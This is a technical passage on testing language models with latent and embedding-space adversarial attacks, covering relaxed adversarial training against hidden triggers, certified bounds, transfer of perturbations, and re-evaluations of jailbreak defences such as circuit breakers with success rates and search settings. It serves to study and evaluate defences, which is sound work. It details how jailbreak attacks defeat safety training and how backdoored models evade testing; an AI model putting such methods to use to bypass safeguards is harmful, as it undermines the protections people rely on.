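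Their experiments suggest that steered states are some distance from ordinary ones. In three chat models of up to about a billion parameters, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find a prompt that would reproduce given activations. The method recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the models responded to it normally.

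Even if no prompt can produce a given internal state, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests in front of a new one. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, yet its activations had moved further from the steered state. Another of their attacks forces the answer to begin with "Here". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the compliance rate from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99% under steering. A version of that model with latent adversarial training never complied under the "Here" attack but complied in 91% of cases under steering. A model that fails under steering can therefore be either vulnerable or resistant to an easy attack through text.

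### The relaxation argument

Many perturbed states are unreachable, but searching a larger set that includes them can be easier than searching only the reachable ones. In optimisation, replacing a set of options with a larger, more convenient one is called a relaxation. The maximum over the larger set is at least as high as the maximum over the original set, so any upper bound on it also holds for the original problem.

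Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this idea to cases where searching over inputs is hopeless. For example, a model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. An adversary searching for an input that triggers the bad behaviour would have to factor the number first. But someone might publish the factors after the model's release, and the model would then misbehave.

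In 2019 Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by requiring it only to describe a situation in which the model misbehaves, without constructing the input. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal the same year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. Christiano set two conditions for them. It must remain easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists.

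The two conditions conflict because allowing more pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's task easier but the model's task harder, and eventually impossible. Hubinger gives an example that Christiano's scheme has to exclude: "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". No model could pass a test that assumes the failure being tested for. A ball of activations has the same problem if its radius is large enough to include every state.

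In 2022 Adam Jermyn proposed letting the adversary edit the model's latent state. One model, the Agent, does the task, while an adversary called the Surgeon changes the Agent's activations to cause as much loss as possible. The Surgeon can choose its changes by following the gradient. In the RSA case, it can find the activations that change once the factors have appeared and make that change itself, without needing the factors.

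Jermyn saw that a Surgeon without limits would always win. To make a model output the word "kill", for example, it could just push the final layer's activations towards that word's tokens. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, limiting the size of each change, and letting it alter perhaps no more than 10% of the activations in a layer. Finding the right limits would require experiments on small models.

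The main objection to this procedure is that it penalises a model for states it never enters. A harmless model may contain a circuit that predicts what a dishonest opponent would do. A large enough edit could send that prediction straight to the output, and the tester would record a failure that no input causes. A trigger may even be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads text whose SHA-512 hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of the text) is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does. Training against the edited state would take effort and might remove useful abilities, in order to prevent something that may never happen.

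Hubinger's answer is to weight each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up. If α is a description, x an input during deployment, and C the event that the model behaves unacceptably on x, then

P(C) ≈ max over α of P(α is true of x) · P(C | α is true of x).

A description that almost never applies then contributes almost nothing, however badly the model would behave under it. The product on the right is the probability that the description applies and the model misbehaves, which can't exceed the probability that the model misbehaves. So this formula also gives a lower bound on the probability of misbehavior, and it misses any failures that the best description leaves out.

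Using the same weighting in a latent attack would require knowing how likely the model is to enter a given state in deployment. The whitened and rescaled sets described earlier are a rough substitute, since they allow less movement in directions where activations rarely vary. But a limit fitted to ordinary activations may exclude the state that the relaxation was meant to reach, because no training text contains the factors of RSA-2048.

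A different reply is that the test demands little. Under Christiano's notion of acceptability, a model can make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting and still pass. A model in a bizarre internal state may refuse or produce nonsense, as long as it does nothing harmful. Christiano bet that this requirement wouldn't make a hard training problem much harder. That is more plausible for moderate perturbations than for ones that overwrite most of a layer.

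The relaxation can also be too small. A model might compute its trigger in a scrambled way, with no single internal feature that controls it, so that only a very large change would set it off. Jermyn thought this was unlikely unless the model was actively deceptive, but held that latent adversarial training can't fix a model once robust deception has developed. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* ends up relying mostly on transparency, the ability to see what a model is computing.

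The objection that an attack may find states the model never enters matters much less for testing than for training. A tester with a frozen model loses some time investigating a false alarm, whereas training changes the weights in response to it.

### How far J can rise in a small ball

For a small enough radius, the gradient alone gives a good estimate of J_ball. Near δ = 0,

J(δ) ≈ J(0) + d·δ,

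where d is the gradient at the ordinary state and d·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The attack therefore has to maximise d·δ with ‖δ‖ at most ε. The maximum is ε‖d‖\*, where ‖d‖\*, the dual norm, is the largest value of d·u over all vectors u of norm at most 1.

The dot product d·δ equals the length of d times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Under the Euclidean norm, it is largest when δ has length ε and points along d, so the gain is ε times the Euclidean length of d. Under the max norm, each term dᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|dᵢ|, and the attack reaches this limit by setting δᵢ to ε with the sign of dᵢ. The gain is then ε times the sum of the absolute entries of d, or ε‖d‖₁. These formulas give the gains of 2.24 and 3 in the first toy case.

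The ratio between the two gains depends on the dimension D, because the sum of a vector's absolute entries is between 1 and √D times its Euclidean length. At 4,096 dimensions the ratio can reach 64, and for a gradient with normally distributed entries it is about 51. The corners of a max-norm ball of radius r are likewise at Euclidean distance 64r from its centre, and a point picked at random from the ball is typically about 37r away. If the attack perturbs 100 tokens under a single limit, the factor of 64 becomes 640.

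Suppose the entries of d have an average size of m that stays the same as the layer gets wider. The max-norm gain is then εmD, which is the expression Goodfellow and colleagues found for a single linear unit. If the entries are all about equal in size, the Euclidean gain is εm√D, which also grows with width, only more slowly. Whether m really stays the same depends on the network, so width alone doesn't show that a model is fragile. (Fort's scaling law, which relates the number of perturbed dimensions to the amount of output an attack controls, comes up with the experiments on single models.)

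### Curvature, local maxima and restarts

The first-order estimate fails when the gradient changes within the ball. Let K be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes per unit of Euclidean distance. Then J(δ) differs from the straight-line estimate by at most ½K‖δ‖², which gives

J(0) + ε‖d‖ − ½Kε² ≤ J_ball ≤ J(0) + ε‖d‖ + ½Kε².

If the gradient has length 2 and K = 4, the gain is between 0.18 and 0.22 at a radius of 0.1, and between 0 and 4 at a radius of 1. At the larger radius, the gradient at the starting point is almost no help in estimating the worst case. If a tester knew K for the whole ball, the right-hand side would be the upper bound U that the search can't provide, but sampling a few points doesn't establish that K holds at every point. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the gradient can jump, and then no finite K exists.

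Curvature also produces local maxima. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and J has a peak of height 1 at −0.3, a valley at 0.2, and a peak of height 3 at 0.8. A small-step search from zero climbs to −0.3 and stays there, however many steps it takes. A search that starts anywhere above 0.2 reaches the higher peak. Uniformly random starts land there 40% of the time, so five restarts find the higher peak with a probability of about 92%.

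If a fraction q of starting points leads to the highest peak, k independent restarts reach it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.1, ten restarts succeed about 65% of the time and 44 succeed about 99% of the time. With q at one in a million, ten restarts succeed only about once in 100,000 tries. The tester doesn't know q, so even if every restart ends at the same height, a narrow and much higher peak may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues found that peaks had similar heights, which is reassuring for the small images they attacked, but someone who plants a trigger is deliberately trying to build a narrow peak.

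### Certified upper bounds

A certificate has to hold for every point in the allowed set without the tester checking each one. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each activation in the network with a range. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W and b are the layer's weights and biases and |W| contains the absolute value of each weight. A ReLU unit is easier, because the tester can apply it to both ends of the range.

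If each activation in the toy network varies by up to 0.2 around (1, 1), the margin changes by at most 0.2 × (3 + 4) = 1.4 from its midpoint of 2, so it can't fall below 0.6. This proves that the model is correct for all activations in that range. The maximum change is the max-norm gain ε‖d‖₁, and the bound is exact for one linear layer.

The bound becomes loose with more layers, because ranges don't show how numbers depend on each other. If two units hold the same value between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. The problem is severe in attention, which multiplies vectors that depend on the same inputs and then produces weights that must sum to 1.

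*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three attention weights, in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4, to show how plain intervals lose precision. The weights sum to 1, so if the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3. The ranges alone would allow the second to equal the first. The paper's method keeps the sum constraint and tracks the activations as polynomials in the perturbation, which makes its bounds much tighter than plain intervals.

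A second family of bounds uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Lr. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole chain. *WARP* (2026) applies this rule to the inner representations of language transformers after repairing their errors. The bound for the part of the network after the representation is

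L = ‖W̃‖₂ · ‖W_c‖₂ · L_σ.

The bound uses the constant L = L_σ‖W̃‖₂‖W_c‖₂, where W̃ is the repaired weight matrix, W_c is the classifier's matrix, and L_σ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and several other common choices. The norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the right label leads by a margin of at least γ, no perturbation shorter than the certified radius γ/(2L) can change the answer. For example, with L_σ = 1, matrix norms of 3 and 2, and a margin of 1, the certified radius is 1/12.

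The product can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies the results by 0.1 and 2. The product rule gives 6, although the two layers together never multiply a vector's length by more than 0.3. Depth makes this worse, because a residual block adds its update to its input. A block whose update has constant 1 therefore gets a constant of 2, and 32 such blocks give 2³², more than four billion. A certificate that covers only the end of a network avoids most of this growth.

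Recent results for whole transformers cover small models and very small balls. Zhang and colleagues perturb every token's embedding under the max norm. The table shows their results on whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same throughout the ball. Its last column gives the percentage of cases in which neither random sampling nor PGD with restarts found a change.

| Model and attention layer | Radius | Interval bounds | Zhang and colleagues' method | No change found |
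|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 3.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 52.3% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 26.9% | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 10.7% | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The true percentage of stable cases lies between the certified figure and the figure in the last column. The gap between them is 2.5 percentage points in the first layer of GPT-2 small and about 30 one layer later. In GPT-2 medium, a model of 355 million parameters, the gap is almost 50 points, and each example took about 45 minutes. Where the bounds are tight, they also show that PGD came very close to the worst case. On attention scores in the first layer of a small test model, the proven maximum was within 0.5% of what PGD found with 200 restarts.

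For GPT-2 small's actual output, the method certified that the most likely next token stayed ahead of the other leading candidates (20 tokens in all) in 45 of 50 cases. Against the full vocabulary, it certified this in 20 of 50 cases.

Beyond the first layer, the "certified" result depends on an estimate. The method approximates the network by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this allowance from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A fully proven allowance exists, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, with ten restarts of 50 steps each. This is good evidence for the estimate, but a search of this kind can't prove an upper bound.

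The balls are also much smaller than the distances between tokens. By the paper's calibration, the radii of 0.001 and 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so no other prompt of the same length has its embeddings inside such a ball. The certificate covers only continuous perturbations around one prompt and can't rule out that changing a single word makes the model fail.

### Does a perturbation carry over to another model?

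A perturbation of a network's activations is specific to the coordinates in which the network stores them, and two networks can compute the same function in different coordinates. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) base a theorem on this fact in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. The first network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of activations and w is a fixed vector of output weights. The second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input works equally well on both.

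Adding δ to the activations gives a different result. It changes the first network's output by w·δ but the second's by w·(Qδ). The best attack on the first network under a Euclidean limit is δ = εw/‖w‖, which gains ε‖w‖. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the fraction of this gain that carries over to the second network is

R = w·(Qw)/‖w‖²,

the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly turned copy of it. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its average size is about √(2/(πH)) for H dimensions, which is 1.2% at 4,096. The chance that R reaches even 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

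The same set-up provides an exact example of the earlier problem that a latent radius has no natural unit. If Q multiplies every vector by 10, the second network's worst-case gain at the same ε is ten times as large, although the two networks behave identically on every input. J_ball therefore depends on how a network scales its internal states as well as on how it behaves.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they tested the prediction on ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random seed. One perturbation of the pixels, optimised to work on 20 images, fooled new classifiers about as often as those it was optimised on, or slightly less often. Perturbations of hidden layers worked on the classifiers they were optimised on but rarely on others, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. Raising the radius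 made these perturbations stronger on the original classifier but did not improve transfer, and neither did optimising against as many as seven classifiers at once.

In the language-model experiments, 80 embedding vectors were optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests when placed in front of them. Across eight models in three groups with matching dimensions, these vectors almost never worked on a model other than the one they were optimised on. The evidence here is weaker because the attack's success varied a lot between random seeds, even on the original model. The comparison with text attacks also relies on earlier work with other models.

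The attacks did transfer between 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, saved at different points during fine-tuning on three datasets. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for any two of these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment, another similarity measure, reached 0.99 for some of the independent pairs too. Rotating one set of activations doesn't change this measure, so the rotated copies in the theorem can also score high. A high score alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a perturbation will transfer.

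Models that take both text and images showed a similar pattern. Adversarial text optimised on two such models had success rates from 0 to 100% on 14 others. Earlier studies had failed to transfer adversarial images between such models. Gupta and colleagues achieved transfer by skipping the image encoder and the projector, which converts image features into vectors for the language model, and optimising those vectors directly.

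A tester who wants to compare unrelated models therefore has to run a new search on each one. A perturbation may work unchanged across a base model and its fine-tuned versions. That would also help an attacker who has optimised a perturbation on an open base model and can write to the embeddings of someone else's fine-tuned version.

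## Controlled comparisons of step count, step size, radius and layer

A tester who runs a new search on each model also has to choose the search settings, and poor settings can hide a failure. Few published experiments on latent attacks change one setting and hold the rest fixed, and several change two or three together. Some of the most useful evidence comes from embedding attacks, which take little enough compute to repeat many times.

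### The update rule

In 2023 Schwinn and colleagues attacked the token embeddings of Llama2-7b-chat using only the sign of the gradient at each step, without projecting or otherwise limiting the perturbation. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack always produced the opening of a compliant answer, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. The attack also worked without the sign function, but it needed about ten times as many iterations. A test limited to 20 steps would therefore have found most failures with the sign function but probably missed most of them without it.

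The tenfold difference may have more to do with the length of the steps than with their direction. If the gradient has length 0.1 and 4,096 entries, a sign step is 640 times as long as a raw gradient step at the same α. A raw-gradient attack with a much larger α might have done nearly as well, but finding that α takes extra runs. Schwinn and colleagues used the sign function to make the attack independent of the gradient's norm. (The comparison of optimisers in *Soft Prompt Threats* comes up with the experiments on single models.)

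### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

The circuit breakers defence fine-tunes a model so that its internal representations of harmful content become orthogonal to the original ones. Its first evaluation, in 2024, included an embedding attack with no size limit. The defence reduced the attack's success rate on harmful requests from 92.1% to 15.7% for a Mistral model and from 80.4% to 9.6% for a Llama 3 model.

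In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) thought these figures looked too good because in other fields an unlimited attack on continuous inputs should succeed every time. They changed three things in the original code and kept its evaluation script.

| Evaluation | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
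| New update rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting success in any of 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

The first change replaced raw gradient steps with sign steps. Schwinn and Geisler had noticed that the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. They kept the old value of α, but the new rule still changed the size of the steps.

The second change was to start the search from ordinary text instead of a row of repeated letters. With the original starting point, the defended models often wrote the target text correctly and then kept repeating the same letter. The search had raised J as intended, but the judge, a language model that reads the whole response, found nothing harmful in it. Starting from ordinary text fixed this. Schwinn and Geisler report the new rule and the new starting point only together, so the table doesn't show how much of the 42-point rise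 each one caused.

Schwinn and Geisler's third change affected the measurement as well as the attack. They generated 20 responses to each request at intervals during the search and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. If each response independently had a 9.6% chance of being harmful, this rule alone would raise the success rate from 9.6% to 87%. The true effect would be smaller because requests differ in difficulty and the responses aren't independent, but a best-of-20 rate still can't be compared with a single-response rate. The fair comparison is with other models under the same rule, and the attack also reached 100% on each of three chat models without circuit breakers.

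Counting the best of many responses also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it would wrongly count 18% of requests as broken after 20 harmless responses to each. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random responses by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, though other responses to the same request really were harmful. Among 20 responses marked harmless, three were harmful. The judge's errors therefore can't explain much of the result.

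The re-evaluation shows that circuit breakers don't stop an attacker who can supply any embeddings and try repeatedly. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless against text attacks, which Schwinn and Geisler left for later tests. They call the embedding attack unrealistically strong for models behind a commercial interface and recommend it as a sanity check.

It also shows why testing an attack on an undefended model isn't enough. The original attack had success rates of 80% or more on undefended models, then failed on the defended ones for reasons that had little to do with whether a damaging perturbation existed. Similarly, PGD barely affected Croce and Hein's defended image classifier until they rescaled the logits. Schwinn and colleagues describe a decade of such episodes in computer vision and cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) among those who had to correct earlier evaluations.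 Later researchers broke most of the defences, often with standard attacks that predated them.

### Whether the radius has any effect

Published attacks on hidden layers usually specify a radius, a step size and a step count, and the three values have to be compatible. If the steps are too small or too few to reach the boundary, the projection has no effect and the perturbation stays smaller than the stated radius.

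Three papers from 2026 give settings that can be checked for this. All three use the attack inside latent adversarial training, where the model's weights change in response to it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) trains models this way as a baseline for its own defence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) aims to stop a model from repeating private details in the documents it processes. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while the attack pushes it to agree. For contrast, the table includes the default settings for an iterative attack on images from *Gradient-based attacks*, a page in the documentation of the Foolbox software library.

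| Source | What the attack perturbs | Steps | Step size | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 | 16 | 0.001 | 6 (Euclidean) |
| Duddu and He | Four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of depth | 8 | 0.001 | 2 (Euclidean) |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24, 30 | 16 | Not given | 6 (Euclidean) |
| Foolbox | Pixels | 10 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

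With the image defaults, a search from zero can reach the boundary in six steps and use the remaining four to improve its direction, if each step is 0.05 long in the norm that sets the limit. Foolbox can automatically search for a better radius and step size while keeping their ratio constant.

With the settings of Assogba and colleagues, a search that starts at zero may stop well inside the radius. Suppose the update rule moves each entry of δ by about 0.001 per step, as the sign rule does and as Adam does at first. After 16 steps in the same direction, each entry has moved 0.016. For a token vector with 4,096 entries, the perturbation then has length 0.016 × √4,096, or about 1.02, which is about a sixth of the radius.

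If the limit of 6 applies to each token separately, it can't bind, and a radius of 60 would give exactly the same attack. If it applies to the whole prompt, the lengths combine across tokens. A perturbation of n tokens can reach about 1.02√n, which passes 6 at 35 tokens. The general condition for the radius to matter is

n ≥ (ε / (Tα√D))²,

where n is 1 for a per-token limit. For Duddu and He's settings the reach per token is about 0.51, so a radius of 2 would need 16 tokens. With the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, a model both papers use, the numbers rise to 40 tokens for Assogba and colleagues and 18 for Duddu and He.

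The distance an attack can cover depends heavily on the update rule. Normalised steps of 0.001 would cover a total of 0.016, far too little to reach either radius on a prompt of any length. Raw gradient steps could reach a radius of 6 only if the gradient had an average norm of at least 375.

The starting point matters just as much. A random start is already close to the boundary, so the projection would act from the first step. But if the search then moves only 1.02 per token under a per-token limit of 6, most of the final perturbation is still the initial random vector. A tester could easily mistake this for a strong attack because its norm would be 6.

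Neither paper's description of the attack specifies the inner optimiser or whether the norm is taken over one token or the whole prompt. If the limit applies per token, if the search starts at zero, and if each entry moves by about the stated step size at each step, then the step count and step size determine the strength of the attack and the radius has no effect. The code would show whether the radius matters, as would a record of how often projection shortened the perturbation.

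When the radius doesn't bind, step counts are hard to compare because going from 8 to 16 steps at the same step size α doubles the distance the search can travel as well as the number of updates. To separate the two effects, a tester can first run 16 steps at α/2, which makes the path finer without extending its maximum length. Running 16 steps at α then shows what the extra distance adds.

### Sweeps of layer and radius

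Merzouk and colleagues varied the layer and the radius on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. For each setting, they trained the model against the attack and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Their sweeps therefore show which perturbations are most useful for training, which may not be the ones that break a frozen model most easily.

Training with the attack restricted to a single layer reduced the success of harmful requests most when that layer was one of layers 8 to 16, and much less when it was the embedding layer or the final layer. Simultaneously attacking the embeddings and the four layers that Sheshadri's team also used reached any given success rate in fewer training steps than attacking the best single layer.

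Merzouk and colleagues suggest that middle layers hold the abstractions that matter here, because the network has already processed the surface features of the words but hasn't yet determined its output. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The advantage of five places over one is hard to attribute to the number of places alone, because each extra place adds its own perturbation. A fairer comparison would give the five perturbations the same total budget as the single one.

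In the radius sweep, harmful requests succeeded less often as ε grew, but increases beyond ε = 1 clearly had less effect. Merzouk and colleagues chose ε = 6 for their main experiments. They regard the plateau as a sign that the exact value doesn't matter, so they reused 6 on Llama and Mistral models.

The radius check suggests another possible reason for the plateau. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers per token. If the attack used the step size of 0.001 that Assogba and colleagues give for a very similar set-up, with sign-like steps from zero and a per-token limit, then 16 steps would produce a perturbation of length about 1.02. Raising the radius above that would have almost no effect, and the results would level off where they did. The plateau would then come from the search running out of steps, and it would not show how the model responds to larger perturbations. One sweep with a larger step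 size would test this. If success fell further at ε = 3 or 6 once the search could reach those radii, the original plateau was an artefact.

Either way, the value of 1 is specific to one model, one training objective and one combination of layers, so it shouldn't be treated as a natural perturbation size for other attacks.

### Why the same radius differs with depth

A perturbation of radius 6 tends to be a smaller relative change at later layers, because the residual stream's vectors tend to get longer as layers add to them. For example, if a vector starts at length 10 and receives 24 orthogonal updates of length 10, the squared lengths add up and the vector ends at length 50. A perturbation of length 6 would be 60% of the vector's length at the start and 12% at the end.

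Layer normalisation makes this ratio important. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) gives the equations for a standard transformer layer, in which the attention and feed-forward blocks each take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. RMSNorm, a common version of layer normalisation, divides the vector at each position by the root mean square of its entries. Apart from learned rescaling, the copy always has the same length, so the block's input depends only on the direction of the stream.

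A perturbation δ at right angles to the original stream vector h turns the vector's direction by an angle whose tangent is ‖δ‖/‖h‖. For a perturbation of length 6, the angle depends on the length of h as follows.

| Length of h | Relative size of δ | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 31° |
| 56 | 11% | 6.1° |
| 600 | 1% | 0.6° |

The middle row uses the typical length given earlier for layer 1 of GPT-2 small. A perturbation along h only stretches h, and normalisation removes the stretch before the next block processes the stream. The stretch remains in the stream, however, and makes every later update relatively smaller. LayerNorm, an older version of the normalisation, also subtracts the average of the entries, so it cancels any perturbation that adds the same number to every entry, even one at a corner of the max-norm box.

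Normalisation also affects the search. When h is ten times as long, the same small δ changes the normalised copy a tenth as much, so the gradient through the block is a tenth as large. Raw gradient steps are then a tenth as long, and a hundredth as long relative to h. Sign steps stay the same length, so they are a tenth as long relative to h. The same α therefore gives different attacks at different depths under either rule.

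Setting ε to a fixed proportion of the activation norm, as Casper and colleagues do, corrects for the length of the activation vector but not for how later blocks change the perturbation. A perturbation at layer 4 passes through many more blocks than one at layer 28, and those blocks may amplify or dampen it. A tester can calibrate for both effects by measuring, at each layer, how long a random perturbation must be to change the model's output probabilities by a chosen amount. Radii set as multiples of that length are easier to compare between layers, though they still depend on the prompts used for calibration.

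This makes the layer sweep of Merzouk and colleagues harder to interpret. If every layer had the same radius, the final layers may have done worse partly because the perturbation barely changed the direction of the long vectors there. The embedding layer, where vectors are usually shortest, may have done worse for the opposite reason, because the perturbation was so large relative to the vectors that it destroyed the prompt's meaning and left the model little to learn from.

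### When a successful attack hardly changes the norm

Easley and Farquhar tested a defence that changes how a model represents its instructions. Their attack optimises the embeddings of a harmful request to make the model begin a chosen harmful answer. Without restrictions, the attack succeeded almost every time against every defence they tried, so they couldn't use it to rank the defences.

The paper concludes that geometric limits, such as a size limit, leave little room to control the strength of the attack. The ratio of lengths and the cosine similarity between the successful embeddings and the original ones were both very close to 1.

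However, both measures are poor at detecting small changes. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, the distance between them is still 14% of that length. At 0.999 it is 4.5%. A Euclidean bound on δ limits this distance directly, so a tight enough radius could in principle still separate strong defences from weak ones. Their observation does show that being close to the original by the usual measures is no evidence that a perturbation is harmless or that some prompt could produce it.

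Easley and Farquhar used two other restrictions. The first limits the attack to a fixed share of the embedding dimensions, from all of them down to one in 32. In Gemma 2 9B, the smallest share is 112 of 3,584 entries, the same ones in every token's vector. The second sets any gradient entry below a threshold to zero, so the attack can't make very fine adjustments. They see both as limiting how many bits of information the attacker can use, an idea close to Fort's count of the bits in an activation vector.

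The table gives the success rates when the threshold is in place and the attacker controls all dimensions. Gradient difference is a training method that raises the loss on unwanted outputs and lowers it on wanted ones. LIRA is Easley and Farquhar's defence, and its variant AdLIRA alternates the defence with training the early layers to get around it.

| Model tested | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
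| As released | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 28.1% |

Limiting how many dimensions the attacker controls reveals differences between the defences, as intended. On Gemma, AdLIRA blocked more attacks when the attacker controlled every dimension than the other defences did when the attacker controlled only one dimension in 32.

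The threshold limits the search, though, and a real attacker can ignore it. A defence can score well by making gradients small, because more of their entries then fall below the threshold, even if the damaging perturbations still exist. The same weakness misled earlier evaluations of image defences. The threshold also depends on how the tester writes the objective. Averaging the loss over 16 target tokens instead of summing it divides every gradient entry by 16, so the same threshold removes many more of them. The share of dimensions has neither problem, because it restricts δ itself and stays the same however the search works. AdLIRA's advantage is best read as evidence that failures became harder to find with this search, since the unrestricted runs show that they still exist.

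The rates for circuit breakers show how much such choices matter. Embedding attacks succeeded against the defence 9.6% of the time in the original evaluation on Llama 3, 65.6% in Easley and Farquhar's test on Llama 3.1, and 100% in the re-evaluation by Schwinn and Geisler. The base models and training runs differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but each figure is hard to interpret without the attack settings used.

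### More steps can lower the success rate

Extra steps can't lower the best value of J a search has found, but they can make the model's behaviour less useful to an attacker, because J usually measures only the probability of a short target.

*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) gives the clearest measurements. The attack replaces the whole input of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, including any request, with vectors optimised to make the model begin a chosen harmful answer. An attack counts as successful if the output starts with the target, contains no refusal phrase and isn't mostly repetition after the target. The table gives the success rates at three points in the search when the starting vectors are drawn at random around the average token embedding.

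| Length of input | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 vectors | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 100 vectors | 72% | 38% | 18% |

The paper calls the decline overfitting. With 100 vectors, the search can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers to fit a target of perhaps a dozen tokens. It keeps adjusting them long after the target has become likely, and the model ends up repeating itself once the target is finished. Schwinn and colleagues had seen the same repetition in some of their attacks. With a single vector, the search has far fewer numbers to adjust and so can overfit much less, and its success rate hardly falls.

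A second experiment helps separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the distance travelled. The search had no size limit and used sign steps of 0.009, so each entry could move by up to 0.9 in 100 steps and 9 in 1,000. Every entry was then clipped to within a set number of standard deviations of the vocabulary's average embedding. The inputs of 40 and 100 vectors were half real token embeddings and half random vectors.

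| Length of input | Clipping range | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | None | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 vector | 5 standard deviations | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 vector | 20 standard deviations | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| 40 vectors | None | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 vectors | 5 standard deviations | 82% | 87% | 83% |
| 40 vectors | 10 standard deviations | 82% | 58% | 62% |
| 100 vectors | None | 65% | 40% | 30% |
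| 100 vectors | 5 standard deviations | 70% | 58% | 60% |

With 40 vectors and a tight range, the success rate stays about the same from 100 steps to 1,000. Most of the decline in the unlimited search therefore seems to come from how far the vectors drift rather than from the number of steps itself. The same tight range nearly disables the attack on a single vector, which needs a wider range. A size limit can raise the measured success of one attack and lower that of another on the same model.

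A tester who measures success only at the last step can underestimate the attack. In the unlimited search with 100 random vectors, the success rate was 72% after 100 steps but only 18% after 1,000. Keeping the δ with the highest J wouldn't help, because J may still have been rising while the text got worse. The tester has to generate and judge text at several points during the search. Counting the best of those points gives every model more chances to fail, as in the re-evaluation of circuit breakers, so the comparison models need the same number of tries.

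### Checks on a single run

Testers need to check a run's settings mainly when a search finds nothing or when they want to say how strong an attack was.

Plotting J and the norm of δ at each step also reveals faults other than a wrong sign. If J oscillates, the step size is too large. If J is still rising at the last step, the search stopped too early. If the norm never reaches ε, the radius had no effect. If the norm stays at ε from the start while J barely changes, the search may have done little more than keep its random starting vector.

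The next test is to increase the step count T. If doubling T changes neither J nor the judged behaviour, the search has probably converged, at least from that starting point. Restarts then show whether other starting points reach a higher J. The worst result for each prompt matters most, but the spread across restarts is also informative. If only one restart in ten finds a failure, more restarts would probably uncover failures on other prompts.

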